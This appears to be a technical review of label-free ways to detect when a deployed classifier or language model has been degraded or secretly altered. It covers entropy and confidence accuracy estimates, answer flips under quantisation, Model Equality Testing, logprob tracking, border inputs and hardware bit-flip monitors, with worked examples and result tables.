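Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should ignore harmless shifts altogether. They count a shift as harmful if the error rate on new data, *R*(new), exceeds the old one by more than a tolerance *ε* that the user picks in advance:

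$$R_{\text{new}}>R_{\text{old}}+\varepsilon$$

They set the tolerance at 10 per cent and tested a digit classifier on images distorted in several ways. Moving the digit within the frame was the only distortion that consistently triggered the alarm, though it is arguably the mildest to a human eye. In a second experiment they added three thicknesses of fog to photographs, and only the thickest consistently reduced accuracy by more than the tolerance. How different the data look is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy will fall. A change in the mix of classes can even raise accuracy, depending on the mix in the training data.

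Their test is sequential, so it can run continuously without extra false alarms, but it needs true labels for at least some of the new data. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replaced those labels with a second model that predicts the size of the first model's error from each input. Although the second model explained less than 30 per cent of the variation in the errors on four datasets, including house prices and bicycle rentals, it still caught between 40 and 90 per cent of the large errors with a threshold tuned on labelled data. In most tests, fewer than a quarter of the cases it flagged were false positives.

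This design can't detect silent corruption, because the error predictor uses only the input, not the main model's output. If the main model breaks while the traffic stays the same, the predicted errors also stay the same and nothing triggers the alarm. Amoukou and colleagues designed it for changing data, though they mention an alternative that uses the main model's own confidence as the stand-in for error, which would at least respond to damage. Later work has mostly kept to the problem of changing data. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also assumes a fixed model and data that change over time.

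### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A perfectly calibrated classifier is right on 80 per cent of the images where it gives its top class a probability of 0.8. Its average confidence equals its accuracy, so its accuracy can be estimated without labels. In practice, classifiers' average confidence is usually higher than their accuracy. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) therefore estimates the change in accuracy from the change in average confidence between old and new data. If accuracy on the old data was 80 per cent, and average confidence falls from 90 per cent to 78 per cent on the new data, the estimated accuracy on the new data is 68 per cent.

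Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed a three-step method called average thresholded confidence (ATC) in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*.

1. Measure accuracy on labelled data of the familiar kind. Suppose it is 80 per cent.
2. Find the confidence threshold that 80 per cent of those inputs exceed, say 0.7. Negative entropy can serve as the score instead of confidence.
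3. Count how many of the new, unlabelled inputs exceed the same threshold. If 65 per cent do, the estimated accuracy is 65 per cent.

Garg and colleagues tested ATC on image and text classifiers. These are some of the average errors, in percentage points, after they had recalibrated each classifier on the familiar data:

| New data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC with entropy |
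|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial distortions | 11.9 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet photographs, newly collected or in other styles | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Amazon product reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Non-living objects of kinds absent from training | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

ATC did best in all four rows, but an error of 18 points on unfamiliar kinds of object would make the estimate useless as an alarm. Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can work for every kind of shift, because labelled old data and unlabelled new data don't determine the right answers to the new data. Several sets of answers can fit the same evidence, and each would give the classifier a different accuracy, so every method has to assume something about what has changed.

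ATC explicitly assumes that the classifier stays fixed. It needs this assumption because confidence and entropy don't depend on which answer has which probability. If a software fault swapped a classifier's outputs for cats and dogs, ATC's accuracy estimate would stay the same.

### Entropy Sentinel

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, apply the idea to language models to find the subjects in which a model is doing badly, without having a person or another model mark every answer. For each token in a response, they approximate the token entropy from the 20 largest next-token probabilities. When they recalculated the figures for one model with the whole vocabulary, the results hardly changed. They reduce the entropies for each response to a few summary statistics, such as the mean, the maximum and several percentiles. A random forest (a collection of decision trees),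 trained on marked answers, converts those statistics into a probability that the response is correct. The average of these probabilities over all the responses in a subject is the estimated accuracy.

The researchers tested nine open models from six families, with 3 billion to 20 billion parameters, on ten mathematics and science benchmarks. In the main test, they trained the random forest on two benchmarks, one of school word problems and one of olympiad problems, and used it to estimate accuracy on the other eight. The average error was 3 points for Phi-3.5-Mini, 7 to 9 points for six models, 13 for Qwen3-8B and 15 for GPT-OSS 20B. The correlation between estimated and true accuracy was at least 0.9 for eight of the nine models, so the method ranked subjects by difficulty better than it measured accuracy.

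The choice of training questions mattered more than the choice of statistics or classifier. When the random forest and its variants were trained on only one benchmark, the median error rose to between 20 and 27 points, depending on the model. Very hard benchmarks gave the worst results because they contained too few correct answers to learn from. Across all training sets, the simpler method of applying ATC to the maximum entropy in each response had a median error of 8 points, compared with 13 for the random forest.

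An estimator with errors of 7 to 9 points can still detect a 5-point fall in accuracy, which would already be serious, if the error is constant. A constant error cancels when the same estimator runs on the same subject before and after the fall. For example, if it estimates a model's accuracy at 68 per cent when the truth is 60, and later at 63 when the truth is 55, it has measured the fall correctly. This works only if the relation between entropy and accuracy stays the same.

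Even in healthy models, the relation depends on the task. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also tried the method on real chat requests in 11 categories, using scores from a GPT-5.4-Mini judge in place of correct answers. They trained the random forest on ten categories and used it to predict scores for the eleventh. Its estimates correlated with the judge's scores at 0.79 to 0.91 for four models. For the other five, the correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.54, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers couldn't explain why the method worked for some models and not others.

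The relation between entropy and quality can also reverse. In mathematics, Phi-3.5-Mini's wrong answers tended to have higher token entropy, but in the chat test, the judge gave better scores to the categories where the model's mean entropy was higher, with a correlation of 0.91. One possible reason is that creative requests allow many good continuations, while a small model struggles with code and mathematics. An operator who sees mean entropy rise on mixed traffic therefore can't tell from that alone whether quality has gone up or down.

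Memoli Buffa and Del Corro warn that new prompt instructions or answer formats can shift entropy even when the model's ability hasn't changed, and they advise retraining the estimator whenever the serving configuration changes. An operator can do this after a planned update, but won't know to do it after an unauthorised or accidental change, and the estimator's figures will look as reliable as before.

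### Answer entropy and individual wrong answers

Many services return no logprobs, but anyone can ask the same question several times. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether disagreement among the answers predicts that the most common one is wrong. The researchers gave four models from OpenAI and Anthropic 50 school mathematics problems, 50 multiple-choice exam questions and 30 formatting instructions, such as listing three colours in a particular data format. They sampled five responses to each item at a temperature of 0.7, extracted the final answer from each response and calculated the answer entropy.

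All five answers agreed in 421 of the 520 combinations of prompt and model, and the agreed answer was wrong in 40 of these (9.5 per cent). In the other 99, the most common answer was wrong 61 times (61.6 per cent). Keeping only the unanimous answers would have raised accuracy from about 81 to 90.5 per cent.

Zhao got a much smaller gain from answer entropy on school mathematics, and the results by task help to explain the difference. The AUC for picking out wrong answers was 0.96 on the formatting instructions, but only 0.68 on mathematics and 0.66 on multiple choice. Formatting answers could only pass or fail, so any inconsistency was close to being an error in itself.

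Answer entropy can't detect the 40 unanimous errors, which make up two-fifths of all the errors in the study. Errors of this kind could mislead a monitor after damage. Suppose an operator estimates accuracy by counting 9.5 per cent of unanimous answers and 61.6 per cent of divided ones as errors. On the original data, this gives the correct accuracy of about 81 per cent. Now suppose damage makes the model repeat a single wrong answer in each of 49 of the 99 divided cases, while the error rates in the other cases stay the same. There are now 470 unanimous cases and 50 divided ones, so the operator would estimate about 75 errors and a rise in accuracy to 85 per cent. The true number of errors is about 40 + 49 + 31 = 120, which means accuracy has fallen to 77 per cent.

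### When the model itself changes

Something very like that invented example happens in test-time adaptation, where a deployed image classifier adjusts its own weights to cope with unfamiliar images. The classifier has no labels to learn from, so a common approach is to change the weights to lower the entropy of its predictions. *The Entropy Enigma* (2024) shows that this raises accuracy at first but lowers it if continued, so falling entropy can accompany either improvement or damage. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024) points out that minimising entropy, taken to the extreme, produces a classifier that gives every image the same label with complete confidence.

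In *AETTA*, Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024) tested several ways to estimate a classifier's accuracy without labels as it adapted to new data. They ran six adaptation methods on streams of images with 15 kinds of distortion, one after another. On a dataset with 100 classes, two of the methods, TENT and EATA, ruined the classifier. When TENT failed, the classifier's confidence rose as its accuracy fell, and its predictions became concentrated in a few classes. Even after recalibration, average confidence differed from accuracy by 58 points for TENT and 77 for EATA.

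In the same two cases, a check with labelled images gave a warning of collapse that confidence didn't. Lee and colleagues ran the changing classifier on ordinary images with known labels, and its accuracy on them was within 11 points of the true figure for TENT and within 2 for EATA. For most of the methods that didn't fail, this estimate was far too high, because ordinary images are easier than distorted ones.

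Lee and colleagues also found a label-free repair. They switch off random parts of the network, record how often the prediction changes (the disagreement rate *D*), and then increase the estimated error if the predictions are crowding into a few classes:

$$\text{estimated error}=D\left(\frac{E}{E_{\max}}\right)^{-3}$$

Here *E* is the entropy of the average prediction over a whole batch of images, and *E*ₘₐₓ is its value when all classes are equally common. With 100 classes, *E*ₘₐₓ is ln 100. If the average prediction is spread evenly over only ten classes, *E* is ln 10, half as much, and the estimated error is eight times the disagreement rate. A disagreement rate of 5 per cent then gives an estimated error of 40 per cent. This correction reduced the estimation errors for TENT and EATA to 6 and 4 points.

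Someone without access to a language model's internals can still pool its answers across questions. On a multiple-choice probe set, they would count how often the model answers A, B, C or D overall. A model that drifts towards answering "A" to everything will look more confident on each question, while the entropy of its pooled answers will fall well below its baseline. Pooling won't catch damage that spreads wrong answers evenly over the options.

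The same study tested an existing safeguard similar to an entropy alarm, which resets the classifier to its original weights when a moving average of its entropy drops below a fixed level. This raised TENT's average accuracy by 24 points but made no difference to EATA. Resetting based on the new accuracy estimate raised TENT's accuracy by 37 points and EATA's by 49. A low-entropy alarm can therefore work, but a threshold that suits one kind of failure may miss another completely.

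These failures are an extreme case because TENT and EATA are both designed to lower entropy. A faulty chip or a rounded weight changes a model without targeting entropy, and may well make it less confident. Lee and colleagues show that a relation measured on a healthy model can reverse after the model changes, but not that it usually does.

In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) use a classifier's uncertainty as a stand-in for error. Each time the weights change, they run the new version on a labelled calibration set and choose a new uncertainty threshold, so the alarm does not rely on the old relation between uncertainty and error. This makes sense when the images are changing as well as the model. It would be a roundabout way to detect silent corruption on a fixed probe set, because anyone who can run the changed model on labelled questions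 can measure its accuracy directly.

For language models, the closest evidence comes from quantisation. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that one 4-bit method lowered models' confidence in the right answers, especially on questions where the original model was already unsure. Another study found that the size of the shift varied between model families. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that quantisation only mildly damaged uncertainty estimates in Qwen3 models, with more damage in the smaller ones. In models that handle both images and text, the direction of the effect also varies. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) found that quantisation often improved calibration in models trained on carefully selected data, but that quantising the text component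 raised calibration error by 98 per cent.

Quantisation software uses a small sample of text to determine how to round the weights. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) compared ways of choosing that sample on eight models, and the best choice depended on which aspect of the original model's uncertainty the user wanted to keep. So an operator can't assume that two copies quantised to the same precision will have the same relation between entropy and accuracy.

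*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) sets a threshold for when a model should decline to answer, to keep its error rate below 10 per cent. Quantisation can invalidate a threshold set at full precision, so the method sets a new one on the quantised model. Error rates then stayed below the target at all three precisions tested, though one model became more uncertain at 4 bits and answered fewer questions. An operator who quantises a model can reset the threshold this way, but a customer whose provider quantised it secretly would still be using the old one.

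It is hard to find studies that fit an accuracy estimate on a healthy language model and then apply it, unchanged, to a damaged copy. The experiment would take little computing time, since Memoli Buffa and Del Corro generated all their responses, from nine models on ten benchmarks, in about a week on a single graphics card. Repeating their work with quantised, pruned or faulty copies would show how far their estimates can be trusted after each kind of damage.

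## Experiments on altered copies of known models

Researchers have made hundreds of damaged copies of language models, mostly to compare ways of detecting the damage. They alter a public model by a known amount and test how well each method distinguishes the copy from the original. Because they have both versions, they can measure power, false-alarm rates and AUC directly. Most of the alterations are mild: rounding the weights, deleting some of them, adding random noise, or fine-tuning for a few steps.

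### Answers that change while accuracy doesn't

A flip is a question whose answer changes between two versions of a model. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) counted flips between models from the Llama 2 and Yi families and quantised copies of them. Six quantisation methods changed accuracy by at most 2 percentage points on seven benchmarks, but up to 13.6 per cent of the answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would raise this count by 20 to 40 per cent on multiple-choice questions. An operator without the correct answers can't tell these kinds of change apart and would count them all.

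The near balance between gains and losses is surprising, because any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but only one of the three other options on a four-option question can correct a wrong answer. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the margin, the gap in probability between the model's top two options. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the average margin for Llama 2 70B was 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers changed more easily. One 4-bit method changed 5.0 per cent of its right answers and 13.2 per cent of its wrong ones.

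If a model with those rates gets 650 of 1,000 questions right, about 33 of those right answers become wrong, and about 46 of its 350 wrong answers change. If half of those 46 become right, accuracy falls by only one point, although 79 answers have changed.

Harder questions produced more flips. The same 4-bit method flipped 8 to 16 per cent of answers on MMLU but only 3 to 6 per cent on PIQA, an easier test of everyday physical reasoning. A probe set for counting flips should therefore include hard questions. A repeat count at ordinary temperatures, by contrast, is most sensitive on questions that the model nearly always answers the same way.

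In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) tracked the damage to Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, as they rounded its weights to fewer and fewer bits. They asked each copy the same 8,398 multiple-choice questions. The 8-bit copy, which they used as the reference, got 49.5 per cent right.

| Copy | Accuracy (per cent) | Answers that differ from the 8-bit copy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 49.6 | 5.0 |
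| 6-bit | 49.8 | 15.8 |
| 4-bit | 36.8 | 50.6 |

At 6 bits, nearly one answer in six had changed, but accuracy had not fallen. The apparent gain of 0.3 points is well within the noise, since the standard error of the difference is about 0.4 points. At 4 bits accuracy had dropped by almost 13 points, and at 3 bits it was no better than chance. If a model deteriorated gradually in this way, counting changed answers would give early warning. The alarm threshold would have to be above 5 per cent, because the harmless step from 16 to 8 bits changes that many answers.

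Khan and T used greedy decoding, always taking the option with the highest probability, so sampling noise did not affect the count of flipped answers. At a temperature of 1, even an unaltered model changes many of its answers between draws, which would hide most of the effect. Counting flips therefore works best with greedy decoding, and at higher temperatures a tester has to compare distributions instead.

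### Why flips follow total variation

Felicio counted flips token by token. The original model writes a text, or the tester supplies one, and both models predict each next token from the same preceding words. If each model continued its own text instead, one early change would make nearly every later token differ. Across 802 altered copies of 19 models, the median number of flips per unit of total variation was 1.05, and 95 per cent of the copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29. An average total variation of 0.04 therefore means that about four in every hundred top tokens have changed.

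Total variation limits the number of flips, but that limit doesn't explain a ratio near one, because the copies typically had only 16 per cent of the flips it allows. Felicio explains the ratio with a simplified model in which only two tokens compete at each position. Let *g* be the difference between their log probabilities. The damage shifts this gap by a small random amount Δ, which is equally likely to widen or narrow it. To a first approximation, the total variation at that position is |Δ| multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the top token's probability. If gaps of every size are equally common, with density *ρ*, the average is

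$$\mathrm{TV}\approx\rho\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta|\int_0^\infty\frac{e^{g}}{(1+e^{g})^2}\,dg=\frac{\rho\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta|}{2}.$$

A flip happens when the shift narrows the gap by more than *g*. The share of positions with a gap smaller than |Δ| is *ρ*|Δ|, and half the shifts narrow the gap, so the flip rate is also *ρ*𝔼|Δ|/2 and the ratio is one. In real models, narrow gaps are more common than wide ones, which raises the ratio, but this is largely cancelled by tokens outside the top two, which account for some of the total variation and so lower the ratio.

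Felicio also tested preregistered predictions. On computer code, which the main study had not used, the ratio was between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models tried, but it fell to 0.91 for one of three further models. Kullback–Leibler divergence was a worse guide to flips than total variation. When two reports used different models and texts, the copy with the smaller divergence had more flips in 11 per cent of comparisons, while the copy with the smaller total variation had more flips in 1 per cent.

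Averaging causes much of this trouble. Suppose one text has a divergence of 0.01 at each of 100 tokens, and another has a divergence of 1 at a single token and 0 at the other 99. The average is 0.01 for both. But the number of flips grows roughly with the square root of the divergence at each token, and the average square root is 0.1 in the first text and 0.01 in the second.

Someone who sees only greedy output can use the relation in reverse to estimate total variation by counting changed tokens, as long as both versions continue the same text. Felicio did not test fine-tuning, so the ratio may not hold for a deliberately retrained model.

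### Model Equality Testing

When only sampled text is available, the tester needs a way to decide whether two piles of varied answers came from the same model. Model Equality Testing, the method of Gao and colleagues, scores the similarity of pairs of completions to the same prompt. If *k* is the similarity score (statisticians call it a kernel), *y* and *y*′ are completions from the original model, and *z* and *z*′ are completions from the model under test, then the distance for that prompt is

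$$\mathrm{MMD}=\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')+\mathbb{E}\,k(z,z')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(y,z).$$

The full name of this distance is maximum mean discrepancy. It is zero if the two models are the same, because completions from the two models are then as similar to each other, on average, as completions from just one of them.

The tester can use a permutation test to decide whether an observed distance is too large to be chance. The tester pools the completions, shuffles them into two new groups many times and recalculates the distance each time. The tester reports a change if fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one. The test needs no assumptions about how completions vary.

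The simplest kernel is 1 if two completions match exactly and 0 otherwise. With this kernel, the distance equals the squared distance that Batu and colleagues estimate by counting matches, so this version in effect counts repeated answers. The kernel that Gao and colleagues prefer counts the positions where both completions have the same token. For example, "The cat sat down" and "The cat lay down" match at three of four positions, but the exact-match kernel gives them 0.

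The experiments used both kernels on completions of up to 50 tokens. The results are given as statistical power, in per cent, for an average of ten completions per prompt from each model and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. A watermark is a hidden pattern in word choice that lets a provider recognise its own text.

| Prompts | Alteration | Exact match | Matching positions |
|---|---|---|---|
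| Programming problems | 4-bit weights | 77 | 100 |
| Programming problems | Watermark | 46 | 99 |
| Chat requests | 4-bit weights | 48 | 100 |
| Chat requests | Watermark | 7 | 89 |
| Wikipedia passages to continue | 4-bit weights | 5 | 93 |
| Wikipedia passages to continue | Watermark | 4 | 100 |

Exact matching nearly fails on the Wikipedia passages because there are hardly any repeats. Suppose two completions agree at each token with probability 0.8, independently. They match over five tokens 33 per cent of the time, but over 50 tokens only about once in 70,000. Ten completions of each of 25 prompts contain 1,125 pairs, so a tester would usually find no repeats. The distance is then zero whatever has happened to the model, and the test can't raise an alarm. This also explains why its false-alarm rate on these passages was about 1 per cent, well below the nominal 5 per cent. Programming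 problems constrain the answer more, so repeats are more common.

Gao and colleagues also varied the length of the completions. The power of exact matching rose slightly between one token and five, then fell sharply. A few extra tokens give the models more chances to differ, but beyond that the loss of repeated answers outweighs the gain. This result directly supports using probes with very short answers when counting repeats.

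Counting matching positions also misses some changes, because it depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose the original model writes "red car" half the time and "blue bus" the other half, and an altered one writes "red bus" and "blue car" equally often. Every token is as common in its position as before, so the distance is zero, but exact matching would detect the change immediately. With enough samples, other tests detected copies at 16-bit precision instead of 32 every time, while the power of the matching-positions test rose only slowly. A similar effect may explain this difference.

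The headline result for the matching-positions test is a median power of 77.4 per cent at ten completions per prompt. That median covers altered copies of five models, and the results for individual models differ greatly:

| Model | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Watermark | Unaltered (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93 | 79 | 100 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 8 | 62 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 | 100 | 54 | 6 |
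| Mistral 7B | 89 | 30 | 72 | 4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12 | 6 | 43 | 6 |

In a supplementary test by Gao and colleagues, the detector flagged the 8-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B no more often than the unaltered model. An operator can't assume that a detector with good average power will work on a particular model, and would have to try it on altered copies of that model first. Detection improves with more samples. When the researchers compared characters instead of tokens, which is harder, the power to detect an 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B rose from 30 per cent with ten completions per prompt to 96 per cent with fifty.

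A wrong temperature setting was much easier to detect. With the reference at *T* = 1, the test detected samples at *T* = 0.5 every time for all three models tested, and samples at *T* = 1.5 at least 97 per cent of the time. Answer entropy should also detect this fault most easily, because temperature directly changes how varied the answers are.

### Logprob tracking and TinyChange

Logprob tracking avoids most of the sampling noise by reading the probabilities themselves. The tester sends a very short prompt, asks for one token and records the logprobs that come back, usually for the top 5 to 20 tokens. After *N* requests at each of two times, the tester averages the readings for every token. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference between the averages,

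$$S=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)}-\bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|,$$

where *m* is the number of different tokens that appeared. If a token drops off the list in one reading, the tester fills the gap with the lowest logprob in that reading. For example, if three tokens average −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30 at first and −0.53, −1.17 and −2.29 later, *S* is 0.02. Whether 0.02 is a lot depends on how much the readings vary when nothing has changed, and a permutation test settles that.

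To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange, which makes 58 copies of a model, altered to varying degrees. Some copies are fine-tuned on between 1 and 512 real chatbot conversations, one per step. Others have between a thousandth and all of their weights deleted, or have random noise of different sizes added to the weights. The researchers applied TinyChange to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, making 290 copies. Since logprobs vary with the other requests on a server, they mixed the probes with simulated traffic.

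The study compared logprob tracking with two other methods. One was the matching-positions test of Gao and colleagues, with 25 prompts at *T* = 1. The other was an accuracy test on 100 multiple-choice questions in abstract algebra at *T* = 0.1. All three methods used ten samples per prompt from each model.

| Test | AUC | 95 per cent interval | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprobs of one token | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
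| Accuracy on 100 questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Sampled text | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The accuracy test clearly beat the sampled-text test, which counts somewhat against the idea that output statistics reveal damage before accuracy does. The accuracy test's interval overlaps the one for logprobs, so the advantage of logprobs in overall detection is less certain than their advantage in cost.

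For this accuracy test, Chauvin and colleagues took the absolute difference between the two models' accuracies on each question, then averaged those differences. A gain on one question therefore could not cancel a loss on another, as it can in an ordinary benchmark score, so the test was closer to a count of flips. A team that watches only its overall score should expect less than 0.878.

The text test was also harder because it used long answers at a high temperature instead of single letters at a low one. Knowing the correct answers may have contributed little to the difference. Comparing how often each model chose A, B, C or D would use at least as much information as comparing how often it was right, and would need no answer key. The benchmark results don't include that test, although it is the obvious alternative for monitoring without labels.

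Based on the token counts, the yearly costs cover one sample per prompt every hour, while the AUCs are for tests with ten samples per prompt. At one sample an hour, a logprob monitor needs ten hours after a change to collect a full set of new readings. Taking all ten samples every hour would cost about $1.40 a year for logprobs and $3,300 for the algebra questions.

All three tests had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. On one small model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as a step of full fine-tuning, and 256 LoRA steps moved them about as far as one full step. The researchers used a very low learning rate for both, so the result shows that small changes are hard to detect but doesn't show that LoRA is undetectable in general.

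Chauvin and colleagues also point out that a test on the first token can miss a change that acts later in the reply, such as a setting that shortens answers. It could also miss a wrong temperature if the service calculates logprobs before applying the temperature. The text test would easily detect that fault, so logprobs cannot completely replace sampled answers.

### Border inputs on the same benchmark

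Border inputs, prompts whose two most likely next tokens are tied, can give similar sensitivity without logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues tested them on TinyChange with nine models of up to 9 billion parameters. They tried 20,000 short prompts on each model and found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs per model. Each test used five of these, with 50 reference samples and only three new samples per prompt.

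Border inputs reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year, which pays for a complete test every hour. Model Equality Testing at zero temperature, the next-best method that uses only text, reached 0.61 for the same money and 0.88 for $67 a year. Logprob tracking did slightly better than border inputs, but it works only with services that return logprobs.

These AUCs aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because the researchers extended the benchmark to much smaller changes, such as deleting one weight in a million. They also added zero-temperature versions of the accuracy and text tests and tried different sample sizes. On this harder benchmark, no setting of the accuracy test reached an AUC of 0.88. It detected fine-tuned copies poorly, and less well than the text test did. So the accuracy test's earlier win depends on which changes the benchmark includes and how the tester samples.

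Three samples per prompt can be enough to detect an alteration. Suppose the original model splits 50/50 between two tokens on each of the five prompts, and an alteration makes it always choose the same one. An unaltered model gives three identical tokens on a prompt a quarter of the time, and its observed total variation from the reference is then 0.5. Otherwise the tokens split two to one and the observed total variation is 1/6, so the average is 0.25. The altered model always gives three identical tokens, so its average is 0.5. With five prompts, the standard deviation of the unaltered model's average is about 0.065, so the two averages are nearly four standard deviations apart.

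In this example, counting repeated answers would work just as well. An unaltered model gives unanimous answers on all five prompts only once in 1,024 tests. Real alterations don't break every tie, and some replace one tied token with another, which leaves the repeat count unchanged. Still, a few tied prompts at low temperature look far more promising than ordinary questions as the basis for a repetition alarm that takes little compute.

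### The missing test of entropy and refusals

None of these experiments measured how well plain answer entropy or the refusal rate detects an altered model. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing diversity in *You've Changed*. They had five OpenAI models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and calculated features of each text, such as its emotional tone and the range of words it used. They compared the distribution of each feature between models with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Simple features were enough to tell the models apart.

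A model that repeats one richly worded reply word for word has high lexical diversity but zero answer entropy, because lexical diversity measures the range of words in a text rather than the variety among answers. Telling different models apart is also easier than spotting an altered copy. Gao and colleagues detected most swaps between models every time, and the exceptions were all within the Llama family, but they often had much lower power to detect quantised copies.

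The prompts in these experiments give a model little reason to refuse, since they are single letters, random short strings, Wikipedia passages, programming problems and algebra questions. The results above therefore don't show how often compression or a few steps of fine-tuning would change whether a model refuses. A test of refusal rates would need to include requests near the edge of what the model will answer.

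Part of the gap could easily be filled with existing data. Gao and colleagues released over a million completions from five models, with 5,000 per prompt for each quantised or watermarked copy they ran themselves. Anyone could cut these completions to the first few tokens, calculate answer entropy and the collision rate, and compare the power of these two measures with that of the published tests.

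### Detecting change and detecting harm

A detector can be sensitive to changes in a model without reliably measuring damage. Gao and colleagues compared their distance measure with accuracy on 20 programming problems, using pairs of model versions that included commercial endpoints and copies the researchers had altered themselves. Differences in distance explained about 39 per cent of the variation in the size of the accuracy gap. Some versions that differed from the original scored higher than it did.

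The largest changes in that comparison were clearly harmful. With 4-bit weights, Llama 3.1 8B went from solving 67 per cent of the problems to none. But the 16-bit copy of the same model also scored only 39 per cent, and 16-bit copies were the hardest for the matching-positions test to detect on Wikipedia passages. Twenty problems are too few to measure how much ability was lost, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model that passes the test on one kind of text will perform well on another.

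Changed answers are also a weak guide to which answers are wrong. Khan and T tried to identify the 8-bit copy's errors from its disagreement with a lower-precision copy. The AUC was 0.684, almost the same as the 0.682 from the entropy of the 8-bit copy's own probabilities over the answer options. With a 3-bit copy, one measure of disagreement had an AUC of 0.41, worse than guessing, because the 3-bit copy's output was nearly random and so differed most from the 8-bit copy's confident answers.

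Dutta and colleagues offer some evidence that flips matter even when accuracy holds. They gave quantised models MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations, and had GPT-4 grade the replies. The models with more flips got lower grades. A rise in flips is therefore a reason to investigate a model that has to write long answers. But the flip count can't replace the investigation, because Felicio's two pruned copies had nearly the same flip rate even though one was much worse at mathematics and the other slightly better.

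Gao and colleagues suggest checking a model's quality by hand when the measured distance is large, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest using logprob alarms to trigger a fuller investigation. At GPT-4.1 prices, asking each of the 100 algebra questions ten times costs about 37 cents. Doing this only after an alarm would cost about $20 a year even with an alarm every week, compared with $332 a year for asking each question once an hour.

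## Experiments on hardware faults and degrading training

The experiments so far used altered copies of finished models. They show how small a change an alarm can detect, but an alarm can give early warning only if a model gets worse in stages. Hardware faults in a running model rarely cause such a gradual decline, because a flipped bit usually either has no effect or ruins the model at once. Training can fail more slowly, and the most direct evidence for entropy as an early warning comes from models trained repeatedly on their own text.

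### Why a flipped bit is usually harmless or disastrous

A 32-bit weight consists of one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Flipping the last fraction bit changes the weight by at most one part in eight million. Flipping exponent bit *j*, counting from zero, multiplies the weight by $2^{2^j}$ if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. *TrainSDC* gives this rule for a 16-bit format with the same exponent bits. For the top exponent bit, the factor is 2^128. In a weight of 0.05 that bit is 0, so flipping it produces about 1.7 × 10^37. The next four bits are 1, so flipping any of them shrinks the weight. One bit in 32 can therefore make an ordinary weight extremely large, while flipping most of the others has little effect.

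Sateesan and Dushku (2026), in *TERMon*, flipped random bits in the roughly 600,000 stored weights of a small image classifier. In three separate runs, they measured accuracy after 1, 10, 50, 100, 200 and 500 flips. This gave 18 damaged models, though the six in each run aren't independent because the flips accumulate.

Their monitor computes eight numbers for every image. Two describe the input, three describe activations (the intermediate values inside the network), and three describe the output: the top probability, the gap between the top two probabilities, and the entropy. The monitor flags an image if any of the eight lies outside its normal range for the predicted class. With a healthy classifier, it flags about 1 per cent of images. Each cell below gives the accuracy lost in percentage points, followed by the percentage of images flagged.

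| Bits flipped | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 72.7 / 100 | 0.0 / 1.0 |
| 50 | 49.6 / 66.6 | 72.7 / 100 | −0.1 / 1.0 |
| 100 | 49.6 / 66.5 | 72.7 / 100 | 0.0 / 1.0 |
| 200 | 49.6 / 66.6 | 73.3 / 100 | 0.0 / 1.1 |
| 500 | 61.8 / 81.4 | 73.3 / 100 | 73.7 / 100 |

Eight of the 18 models kept their accuracy, and the monitor flagged their images no more often than the healthy model's. The other ten lost 50 to 74 percentage points, and the monitor flagged most of their images. In the first run, accuracy was intact after 10 flips, had fallen by 50 percentage points after 50 flips, and did not change again until after 200, so a single flip may have caused the drop.

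An alarm based on these eight features cannot give advance warning, because there is nothing to detect before the harmful flip. But it is fast and needs no labels. If it sounds when two of the last three images are flagged, it has at least a 99 per cent chance of catching even the hardest to detect of the ten broken models within 12 images.

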